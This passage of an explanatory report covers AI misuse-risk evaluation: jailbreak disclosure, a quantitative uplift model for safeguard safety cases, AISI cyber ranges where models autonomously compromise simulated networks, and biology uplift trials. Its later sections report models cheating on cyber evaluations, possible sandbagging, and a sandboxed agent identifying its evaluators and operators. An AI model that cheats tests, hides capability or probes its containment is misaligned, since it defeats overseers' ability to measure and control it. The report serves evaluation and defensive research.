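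FAR.AI vetted its technical requests more carefully. Two outside specialists reviewed each one, and the team revised those that seemed unrealistic or had an innocent use. The specialists still disagreed about some of the requests on chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has many legitimate uses. FAR.AI's high cut-off limits the effect of a few doubtful requests.

People also disagree about how serious a jailbreak has to be to warrant action. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed controls that led Anthropic to shut off two of its models for everyone. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal, and that every deployed model has such weaknesses. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, according to F5. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale gives most weight to how much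 a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A shared scale would make companies' decisions easier to compare, but the companies whose models it rates are members of the Forum.

Public red teaming gives outsiders more of a say. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise wrote the challenges, so no company alone decided what counted as a failure. Critics called the exercise stress-testing, with some justification, because such challenges reveal little about how well a model would withstand a skilled attacker. The number of failures in an open event also depends on who takes part and what they try, so it would be a poor way to rank models.

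The better case for public exercises is that they bring in people who think of things the developers have missed. Gray Swan's competitions have since shown that large numbers of outsiders can produce new and effective attacks. Outside these events, people who find a jailbreak often have no safe way to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing. Looking for harmful output can break a company's terms of use, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover it. A company that receives a report judges it in private and has an incentive to play down the problem. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for leading developers, and the two write that even established organisations face these obstacles.

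## From the effort of a jailbreak to an estimate of risk

If an expert needs seven hours to break a system's safeguards, the developer still has to decide whether that is long enough. That depends on how many people want to misuse the system, how long they would keep trying and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine these factors. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to AISI's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the purpose is to let developers tie test results to a level of risk, so that they can set a pass mark for release.

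A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965. Clymer and colleagues' example uses a hypothetical developer and assistant.

### What the red team measures

The developer first states a limit on expected harm, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss per year. AI companies usually describe their risk levels in words, so someone has to convert them into a number. Capability tests have already shown that the assistant is dangerous without its safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with the safeguards, the assistant adds no more risk than a less capable model would.

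Experts then identify the most plausible route to the harm and the people likely to take it. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who work alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count only attempts that last more than two weeks.

The experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route. Members of a red team try to get the assistant to answer these requests, in any order and any wording. Each answer receives a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). Each tester's results form a curve relating the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests answered.

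The curve is more informative than the time to a first jailbreak. If a jailbreak kept working, the seven hours spent finding it would hardly delay someone with months of work ahead, even if a novice took several times as long as the expert. Safeguards delay an attacker by weeks only if the attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to stop newly discovered jailbreaks, and bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests.

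Daily updates and account bans both complicate the test. A red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next daily update, so during the test the developer also updates after every three answers, the most that experts in the example judge a novice could use in a day. Clymer and colleagues would leave the testers' accounts open, as OpenAI did for UK AISI, but tell the testers whenever they would have been banned and add time to their scores. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. Experts estimate how much illegal methods would help, since the testers cannot use them.

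### The risk model

The developer combines the testers' curves into one function and enters it in what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The model needs seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Expert judgement |
| ***D*** | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| ***f*(*t*)** | How the time that attackers invest is distributed | Expert judgement |
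| ***p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*)** | Chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| ***p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*)** | The same chance with the unguarded assistant | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| ***Q*** | Dangerous requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| ***E*(*r*)** | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | The red team |

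The risk without the assistant is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the time attackers are willing to spend:

*R*(none) = *aD* ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The risk with the guarded assistant, *R*(post), has the same form but uses *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*), the chance of success when the safeguards are on. The developer compares the difference with the limit:

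*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

The red team's result enters through *p*ₚₒₛₜ:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

A novice with the unguarded assistant needs time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point later by *E*(*r*) and then has the same chance of success. (The paper prints *p*ₚᵣₑ in the formula for *R*(none), evidently by mistake, since it defines *p*ₙₒₙₑ for that case.)

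Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, that the number of attempts each year is fixed, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the safeguards are on. They admit that some assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can err on the side of caution with each.

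### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 novices a year make an attempt, each success does $50 million of damage, and the developer's limit is $10 million a year. Every ten weeks, half of the novices still trying give up.

The project requires 100 answers. With the unguarded assistant, a novice gets ten a week and finishes in ten weeks. Without the assistant, the project takes 40 weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 5 per cent chance of success, and anyone who stops early has none.

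| | Time to finish | Novices who last that long | Successes per year | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 40 weeks | 6.25% | 0.125 | $6.25m | – |
| **Unguarded assistant** | 10 weeks | 50% | 1 | $50m | $43.75m |
| **Safeguards that cost 10 weeks** | 20 weeks | 25% | 0.5 | $25m | $18.75m |
| **Safeguards that cost 20 weeks** | 30 weeks | 12.5% | 0.25 | $12.5m | $6.25m |

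Doubling the effort from 10 weeks to 20 halves the total harm but cuts the uplift by two thirds, because some of the harm would have happened without the assistant. The assistant is over the limit with the weaker safeguards, but the stronger ones bring it under.

The two-thirds cut would be the same for any number of attempts and any amount of damage, since both multiply every row equally. Comparing two sets of safeguards therefore takes less guesswork than comparing either with a fixed limit. With 80 attempts a year instead of 40, the stronger safeguards would leave an uplift of $12.5 million, and the assistant would exceed the limit. The cut does depend on how long attackers persist. If half of them gave up every 40 weeks instead of every ten, the same doubling would cut the uplift by a little over half.

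### What AISI asks of a test

Clymer and colleagues built their method on five steps that AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* had recommended in February 2025. The first is to turn company policy into a testable requirement. For example, the policy "Users are not allowed to carry out malicious cyberattacks" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. The requirement should preferably name the attackers and state any assumptions.

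The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some, such as regular updates, keep the others effective. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope. Next, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards work, which can come from red teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks. AISI considers it important that outsiders gather some of this evidence or assess it.

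The developer also needs a plan for regular retesting. Finally, it has to explain in writing why the evidence and the plan together satisfy the requirement, and AISI sees value in letting outsiders criticise the explanation.

Even a well-designed test may not measure what a risk estimate requires. The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues gives the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, but the risk model requires the time that a particular kind of attacker would lose over a whole project, with bans and updates in force.

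### Where the estimate can go wrong

Red teamers may not resemble attackers. They might get bored, hold back because they own shares in the developer, or know less about the safeguards than the public will after release. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors who have a record of breaking safeguards and no equity in the developer, pay them large bonuses for success, and drop the weakest. The testers would have at least the information and resources of a novice, including access to black markets and other AI models. These are good precautions against testers who are weaker than a typical novice. But the case requires testers to be better than novices only on average, and an unusually able attacker could do most of the harm. The calculation also excludes skilled groups, because the developer relies on experts' judgement that the assistant would add serious risk only by helping novices.

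One person who posts a universal jailbreak online can remove most of the delay for everyone else. In the invented example, this would push the uplift towards $43.75 million. Clymer and colleagues reply that the harm would take time to follow. When they simulated a release in which the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because most novices still had a lot of work to do. The developer in their paper promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

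The three months come from example settings, not from data, so a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own estimates. The reply also works only for slow projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question.

They do not directly answer the objection that attackers can turn to another model. Their baseline is the risk if the developer does not release this assistant, so it could include the help that attackers get from its rivals. If a rival in the invented example lets novices finish in 20 weeks, the baseline rises from $6.25 million to $25 million, and safeguards that take ten weeks to get past leave no uplift. Doubling that delay would protect nobody, because attackers would use the rival. Taken literally, the formula would then give a negative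 uplift, as if attackers stayed with the slower assistant. The developer's claim about its own product could be correct while the public still faced $25 million of expected harm a year.

Attackers have alternatives to jailbreaking. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In a study of fraud, AISI found that "uncensored" open-weight models gave noticeably more help than models with safeguards, although current text-based models offered limited help overall.

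The number of attackers is the hardest input to check. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so experts have little data to estimate attempts or success rates. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, expressed their threshold in words for a similar reason. They argued that nobody could yet evaluate numerical thresholds reliably, and that linking test results to one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. AISI researchers worked on both papers, so the institute has contributed to both sides of the disagreement.

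Clymer and colleagues call their formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than having no model. They suggest cautious estimates but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They are probably right that the model helps, because a developer has to state its assumptions to use it. But a developer that published only the final figure would hide most of the uncertainty. It should also publish a range for each input and say which inputs could push the result over the limit.

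### When capability tests are enough

A developer needs none of these estimates if the model can't do the dangerous task even without safeguards. This argument, called the inability argument, needs only capability tests. Goemans and colleagues work through it for cyberattacks. Experts list the easiest ways the model could add to the danger. One example is helping someone without technical training find flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model can't help in the easiest ways, it is unlikely to help in harder ones.

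The developer then tests the model on capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises used in place of real hacking. The developer has to justify the choice of tasks and show that the testers elicited the model's best performance. Because no list of attacks can include those nobody has thought of, the developer also watches for new ones after release.

This argument weakens before a model reaches the danger level. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that, as scores approach a threshold, it matters more whether the tasks measure the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). OpenAI was in this position with ChatGPT agent, so it had to rely on safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise has developers argue from inability first, and from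 safeguards once the model has the dangerous capability.

The second argument does not fully replace the first. AISI points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse must still show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Clymer and colleagues assume that their assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself, and a developer would have to recheck that assumption for each more capable model.

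### Bounties and disclosure after release

After release, many more people look for jailbreaks, so an estimate made beforehand goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working and to include members of the public, who earn a bounty for each harmful request they get the model to answer. A disclosure programme also lets outsiders report weaknesses, but need not pay them. If the reports show that evading the safeguards now takes less time, the developer lowers *E*(*r*) and recalculates the risk, and it has to act before the estimate exceeds the limit. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

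In September 2025, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considered how far software security methods could help with safeguard bypasses. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties for finding such bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies advised developers to define success clearly, address known weaknesses before inviting the public, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not make a model safer by itself.

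To update the risk estimate, the developer needs to know how long a jailbreak took to find, as well as that it works. Clymer and colleagues therefore say that a bounty can serve as the continuing test only if the developer sets it up to match the original test. A lack of reports is even harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the reward may be too small to attract skilled people.

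A bounty can also attract too many reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that inaccurate and invented submissions written with AI have overwhelmed software bounties and led some companies to suspend them. A developer that suspended its jailbreak bounty would lose part of the evidence for its safety case while the product stayed on sale.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also notes that companies differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI. If a company does not accept reports of jailbreaks, it may keep overestimating the effort needed for one long after attackers have found an easier method. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the NCSC and AISI left open how companies should work together to handle them.

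## Cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

To argue that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, a developer needs tests hard enough for the model to fail. Capture-the-flag tasks are becoming too easy. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time. Each task also tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

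### How a range test runs

In a typical range, experts arrange computers, services and weaknesses into a chain, so that each step makes the next one possible. AISI starts the chain with initial network access already in place, so the model does not have to trick an employee or find a way in from the internet.

The testers tell the model what to achieve and give it a computer to work from. In the institute's hardest range, this was a virtual machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The model types commands, reads the output and decides what to do next, without human help. As in most capability tests, the testers switch off the safeguards. They also set a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

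Testers can score a run by the number of steps completed or by whether the model reached the goal. The completion rate, or share of runs that reach the goal, can jump after a small improvement in the model. Suppose a model had one try at each of 32 steps and the same chance of passing each one. Raising that chance from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would increase the share of runs it finished from three in ten to six in ten. The example is simplified, since real models can retry a step. A completion rate also stays at zero while a model improves from five steps to 25, so a step count is the better measure of models that cannot yet finish.

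### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

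Three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. Mythos's higher average came mostly from the three runs it completed.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. AISI first credited it with two complete runs in ten and later with three. Repeated runs or a corrected score could explain the change, and a difference of one run is no evidence that the model improved. According to the article, AISI sees such hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer could unintentionally produce a model capable of cyber attacks.

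In May the institute tested an updated build of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also finished three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April build had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its skill with industrial machinery wasn't tested. AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". A safety test of one build may therefore not apply to a later build with the same product name.

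The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already had access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy was the institute's attempt at a harder range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it over five months with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

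The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection monitors individual machines for malicious activity. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password.

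The builders of The Last Ones planted a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) says that Zero Energy has no planted route. A model that solved it had therefore found a weakness its builders did not know about. If a model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", but AISI uses that phrase for The Last Ones.

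AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful runs** | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| **Median time to solve** | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
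| **Median cost** | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in several headlines refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. A fastest time is a poor basis for comparing models, because it tends to fall as testers add more runs.

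Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when needed. Help Net Security reports that the work drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals, and that AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. The institute takes this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The range may explain part of the difference, since a planted weakness reduces the need for original research.

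Constantin also reports AISI's view that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

### How the test conditions affected the result

Zero Energy differed from a real attack in many ways, some of which helped the models and some of which held them back:

| Condition | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber safeguards off** | Overstates what the public could do | The released products have safeguards against this use |
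| **Misconfigured router** | Overstates | The models could skip the outer machines |
| **No security team, human or AI** | Overstates | Nobody could investigate an alert or cut off the intruder |
| **Some Windows protections off, including Credential Guard** | Overstates | Credential Guard makes stored login secrets harder to steal |
| **Security updates from before September 2026** | Overstates, for organisations that update quickly | Later updates might have closed a route |
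| **Narrow goal** | Overstates | A real intruder may also need to find data, remove it and stay hidden |
| **Small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems** | Unclear | Less to search, but also fewer people and neglected machines to exploit |
| **Internet off** | Understates | The models could not look up research or download tools |
| **No human help** | Understates | A skilled person could have steered the model away from dead ends |

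AISI turned off the Windows protections because they did not work well inside the range, where virtual machines ran within other virtual machines.

The range's misconfigured router matters more, because it means that Zero Energy provides no evidence that the models could have got in from outside. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the fault let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services directly, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The fault does not make Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones, which also started after the initial break-in. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to run the next version from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

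GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the fault alone was not enough to solve the range. AISI could measure how much the fault helped by rerunning the Astra models on the repaired version.

The lack of defenders makes the result even harder to apply to a real company. In April AISI said that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but 23 runs succeeded despite it. Nobody responded to alerts, though the median attack took 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to act. A model that knew it had to avoid detection might also have worked more slowly or chosen different methods. The test did not measure how often defenders would have noticed the models or how well the models could hide.

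The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' ability on the range they attacked, because a larger budget or better tools could only have improved it. But the models might do worse against the network AISI meant to build, with its outer layer intact and every protection on. The findings therefore don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies.

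### What ten or twelve runs can prove

A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. An exact 95 per cent interval contains the rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.735

For three successes in ten attempts, the lower end of the confidence interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

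| Range | Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| **The Last Ones** | Claude Mythos Preview, updated | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| **The Last Ones** | GPT-5.5, later count | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

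The intervals for The Last Ones overlap so much that completion rates alone barely distinguish the models. If Opus 4.6 and the April build of Mythos had been equally likely to finish, Mythos would still have had all three successes about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is therefore an important part of the evidence that Mythos was better.

It is also uncertain whether the updated build of Mythos is better than the earlier one. The updated build succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the earlier one in 3 of 10, but if they were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The updated build's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

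The gap on Zero Energy is much clearer. Even if AISI had run GPT-5.6 Sol only three times, two equally good models would have a 1 in 455 chance of producing 12 successes from one and three failures from the other. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would widen its interval to 62–99.8 per cent, but it would still be far ahead of Sol.

More runs would narrow the intervals. Raising the lower end to 90 per cent takes 35 successes in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra would need 23 more. At its median cost, those would come to less than $4,000 in model usage. AISI has published optstop, an open-source tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

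However, Zero Energy is the only hardened network AISI has tested, and more runs on it would not show how often the models could break into other networks. All 23 successful runs attacked the same simulated company, perhaps through the same few weaknesses, so the interval of 74–100 per cent applies only to repeated attacks on that company.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers a useful second measurement, because this security firm's tests include attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra again did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap was smaller:

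| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierCyber, Easy** | 14% | 63% |
| **FrontierCyber, Medium** | 15% | 30% |
| **FrontierCyber, Hard** | 17% | 39% |
| **FrontierCyber, Elite** | None solved | None solved |
| **CyScenarioBench** | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 2 to 4.5 times Sol's on the easy, medium and hard challenges. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every attempt and Sol in none. A single range with one goal can exaggerate the difference between two models in this way if the stronger model is just good enough to pass the hardest obstacle and the weaker one is not. In Irregular's tests, some targets in the Elite challenges remained out of Astra's reach.

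These figures compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says the results show that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI reported no attempt by Mythos on Zero Energy. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

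### Computing budgets

A model can fail a range because it lacks the skill or because the testers stop it too soon. In work with Irregular in 2026, AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. A later AISI study found that raising the token budget changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and the apparent speed of progress.

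Each run of The Last Ones had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached that limit. AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had only 10 million tokens, so a fair comparison would use the number of steps Mythos Preview had completed after 10 million tokens.

A low token cap biases scores downwards, and it can affect strong models more than weak ones. A weak model that gets stuck early gains little from a larger budget, while a strong one may keep making progress. A low cap can therefore give both models similar scores and hide the newer model's improvement.

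This matters for AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the institute measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of eight months. The February figure assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the trend.

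GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit of 2.5 million. Even its fastest run probably used more than 20 million, judging by the cost. Under that limit, the model would almost certainly have scored zero, and AISI might have reported that its new range was still too hard for the model.

The token budget therefore makes the failures less conclusive than the successes. With more tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded in some of the attempts it failed, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would still stand. The median solve cost $168, so few serious attackers would have to stop for lack of money. A developer that uses a failed range test to argue that its model is safe should report the budget and show that the model had stopped making progress before the budget ran out.

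### Cheating

On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task the testers meant to measure. For example, it might find a published solution to a capture-the-flag task, or read the flag from a file the testers left exposed by mistake.

Testers inflate a model's score if they count runs with cheating as successes. If they mark all such runs as failures, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Discarding the runs does not fully solve the problem, because the remaining ones may not be typical. The safest remedy is to close the shortcut and run the test again.

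Some shortcuts take considerable hacking skill, so a cheated run may still be evidence of a dangerous ability, though not the one the test was designed to measure. The router fault in Zero Energy is hard to classify for this reason. Real networks have misconfigured routers, and a human intruder who used one would get full credit, but this fault belonged to the test equipment and removed a stage of the attack that AISI had wanted to measure. When a range has no planted route, its builders cannot simply compare what the model did with an expected solution. They have to read the record of each run and decide whether the model defeated the simulated company's defences or exploited a flaw in the simulation itself.

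That takes a lot of reading when a run contains tens of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool called Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record. Turning off the internet also removes one way to cheat and protects outsiders, a concern after agents in one of the institute's earlier tests acted against real organisations.

A model that recognises a test might also sandbag. In April 2026 AISI put an agent built with OpenClaw inside one of its isolated test environments. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed some of the research done there. The experiment showed that a model can get the information it would need to sandbag, but not that this agent did so. Sandbagging would lower a score, so it is another reason to trust a success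 on a range more than a failure.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the Zero Energy results a significant step up but wrote that they do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that they provide no evidence a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

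Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, because of the state of security that the NCSC commonly finds. Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, which can have old software, forgotten machines and weak passwords. His judgement is as much about British companies' security as about the models, and the range cannot confirm it. But the NCSC sees many real networks, so its opinion deserves more weight than a guess based only on the test score.

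Haigh also expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027 because, as Help Net Security quotes him, they lag the best closed models by four to six months. It would then no longer be very reassuring that AISI tested Astra with its safeguards off. However, when AISI measured the lag, it warned that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same doubt applies to Astra, which made a further jump.

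The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It wants them to take unnecessary services off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and remove old systems that they cannot monitor or update. It also advises them to watch continuously for intruders and practise isolating and restoring compromised machines. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. These measures also work against human intruders, so the case for them does not depend on how closely Zero Energy resembles a real company.

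## Biology trials: measuring what a model adds to a novice's work

A model can attack a cyber range by itself because the whole attack happens on computers. To make a biological weapon, somebody has to grow cells, handle liquids and notice when an experiment goes wrong. A test of biological risk therefore has to include the person who would use the model. It should measure uplift over the internet, which Anthropic calls the most easily accessible alternative.

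### How uplift is calculated

In an uplift trial, two groups of people attempt the same task. Both can use the internet, but only one can also use a model. Researchers then compare the groups' success rates, or their average scores, in one of two ways:

- Uplift ratio = result with the model ÷ result with the internet alone
- Uplift difference = result with the model − result with the internet alone

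The ratio of the two groups' scores and the difference between them can give very different impressions. A model that raises the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent triples it but adds only two percentage points, while doubling the rate from 40 to 80 per cent adds 40 points. The difference is usually more useful for estimating risk, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The ratio also has a maximum that depends on the internet group's score, so if that group scores 25 out of 100, the ratio cannot exceed four.

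### From question sets to people

Researchers can test biological uplift at several levels of realism:

| Test | What researchers measure | What they gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question sets** | The model's own answers | A cheap test that they can repeat on every new model | Any evidence that a person could use the answers |
| **Questions for people** | Novices' answers with and without a model | Evidence of whether novices can get good answers out of the model | Some of the speed, and still any practical work |
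| **Planning tasks** | The quality of a written plan | Evidence of whether people can combine many answers into one project | A clear right answer, since experts have to judge the plan |
| **Laboratory work** | Whether people complete real procedures | Evidence about manual skill, equipment and failed experiments | Low cost, speed and the dangerous material, which they replace with something harmless |

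Models used to do worse than experts on question sets, which provided some reassurance, but on most sets this is no longer true. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concludes that such tests make the danger plausible but are not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop a weapon. The tests leave out important physical obstacles, and Epoch AI thinks only trials of physical work are likely to settle the matter.

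Developers are trying to make question sets more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. But the model still answers alone, so these tasks don't measure how much it helps a novice.

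Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63–6.87). The models did better alone than when novices used them.

### Anthropic's planning trial

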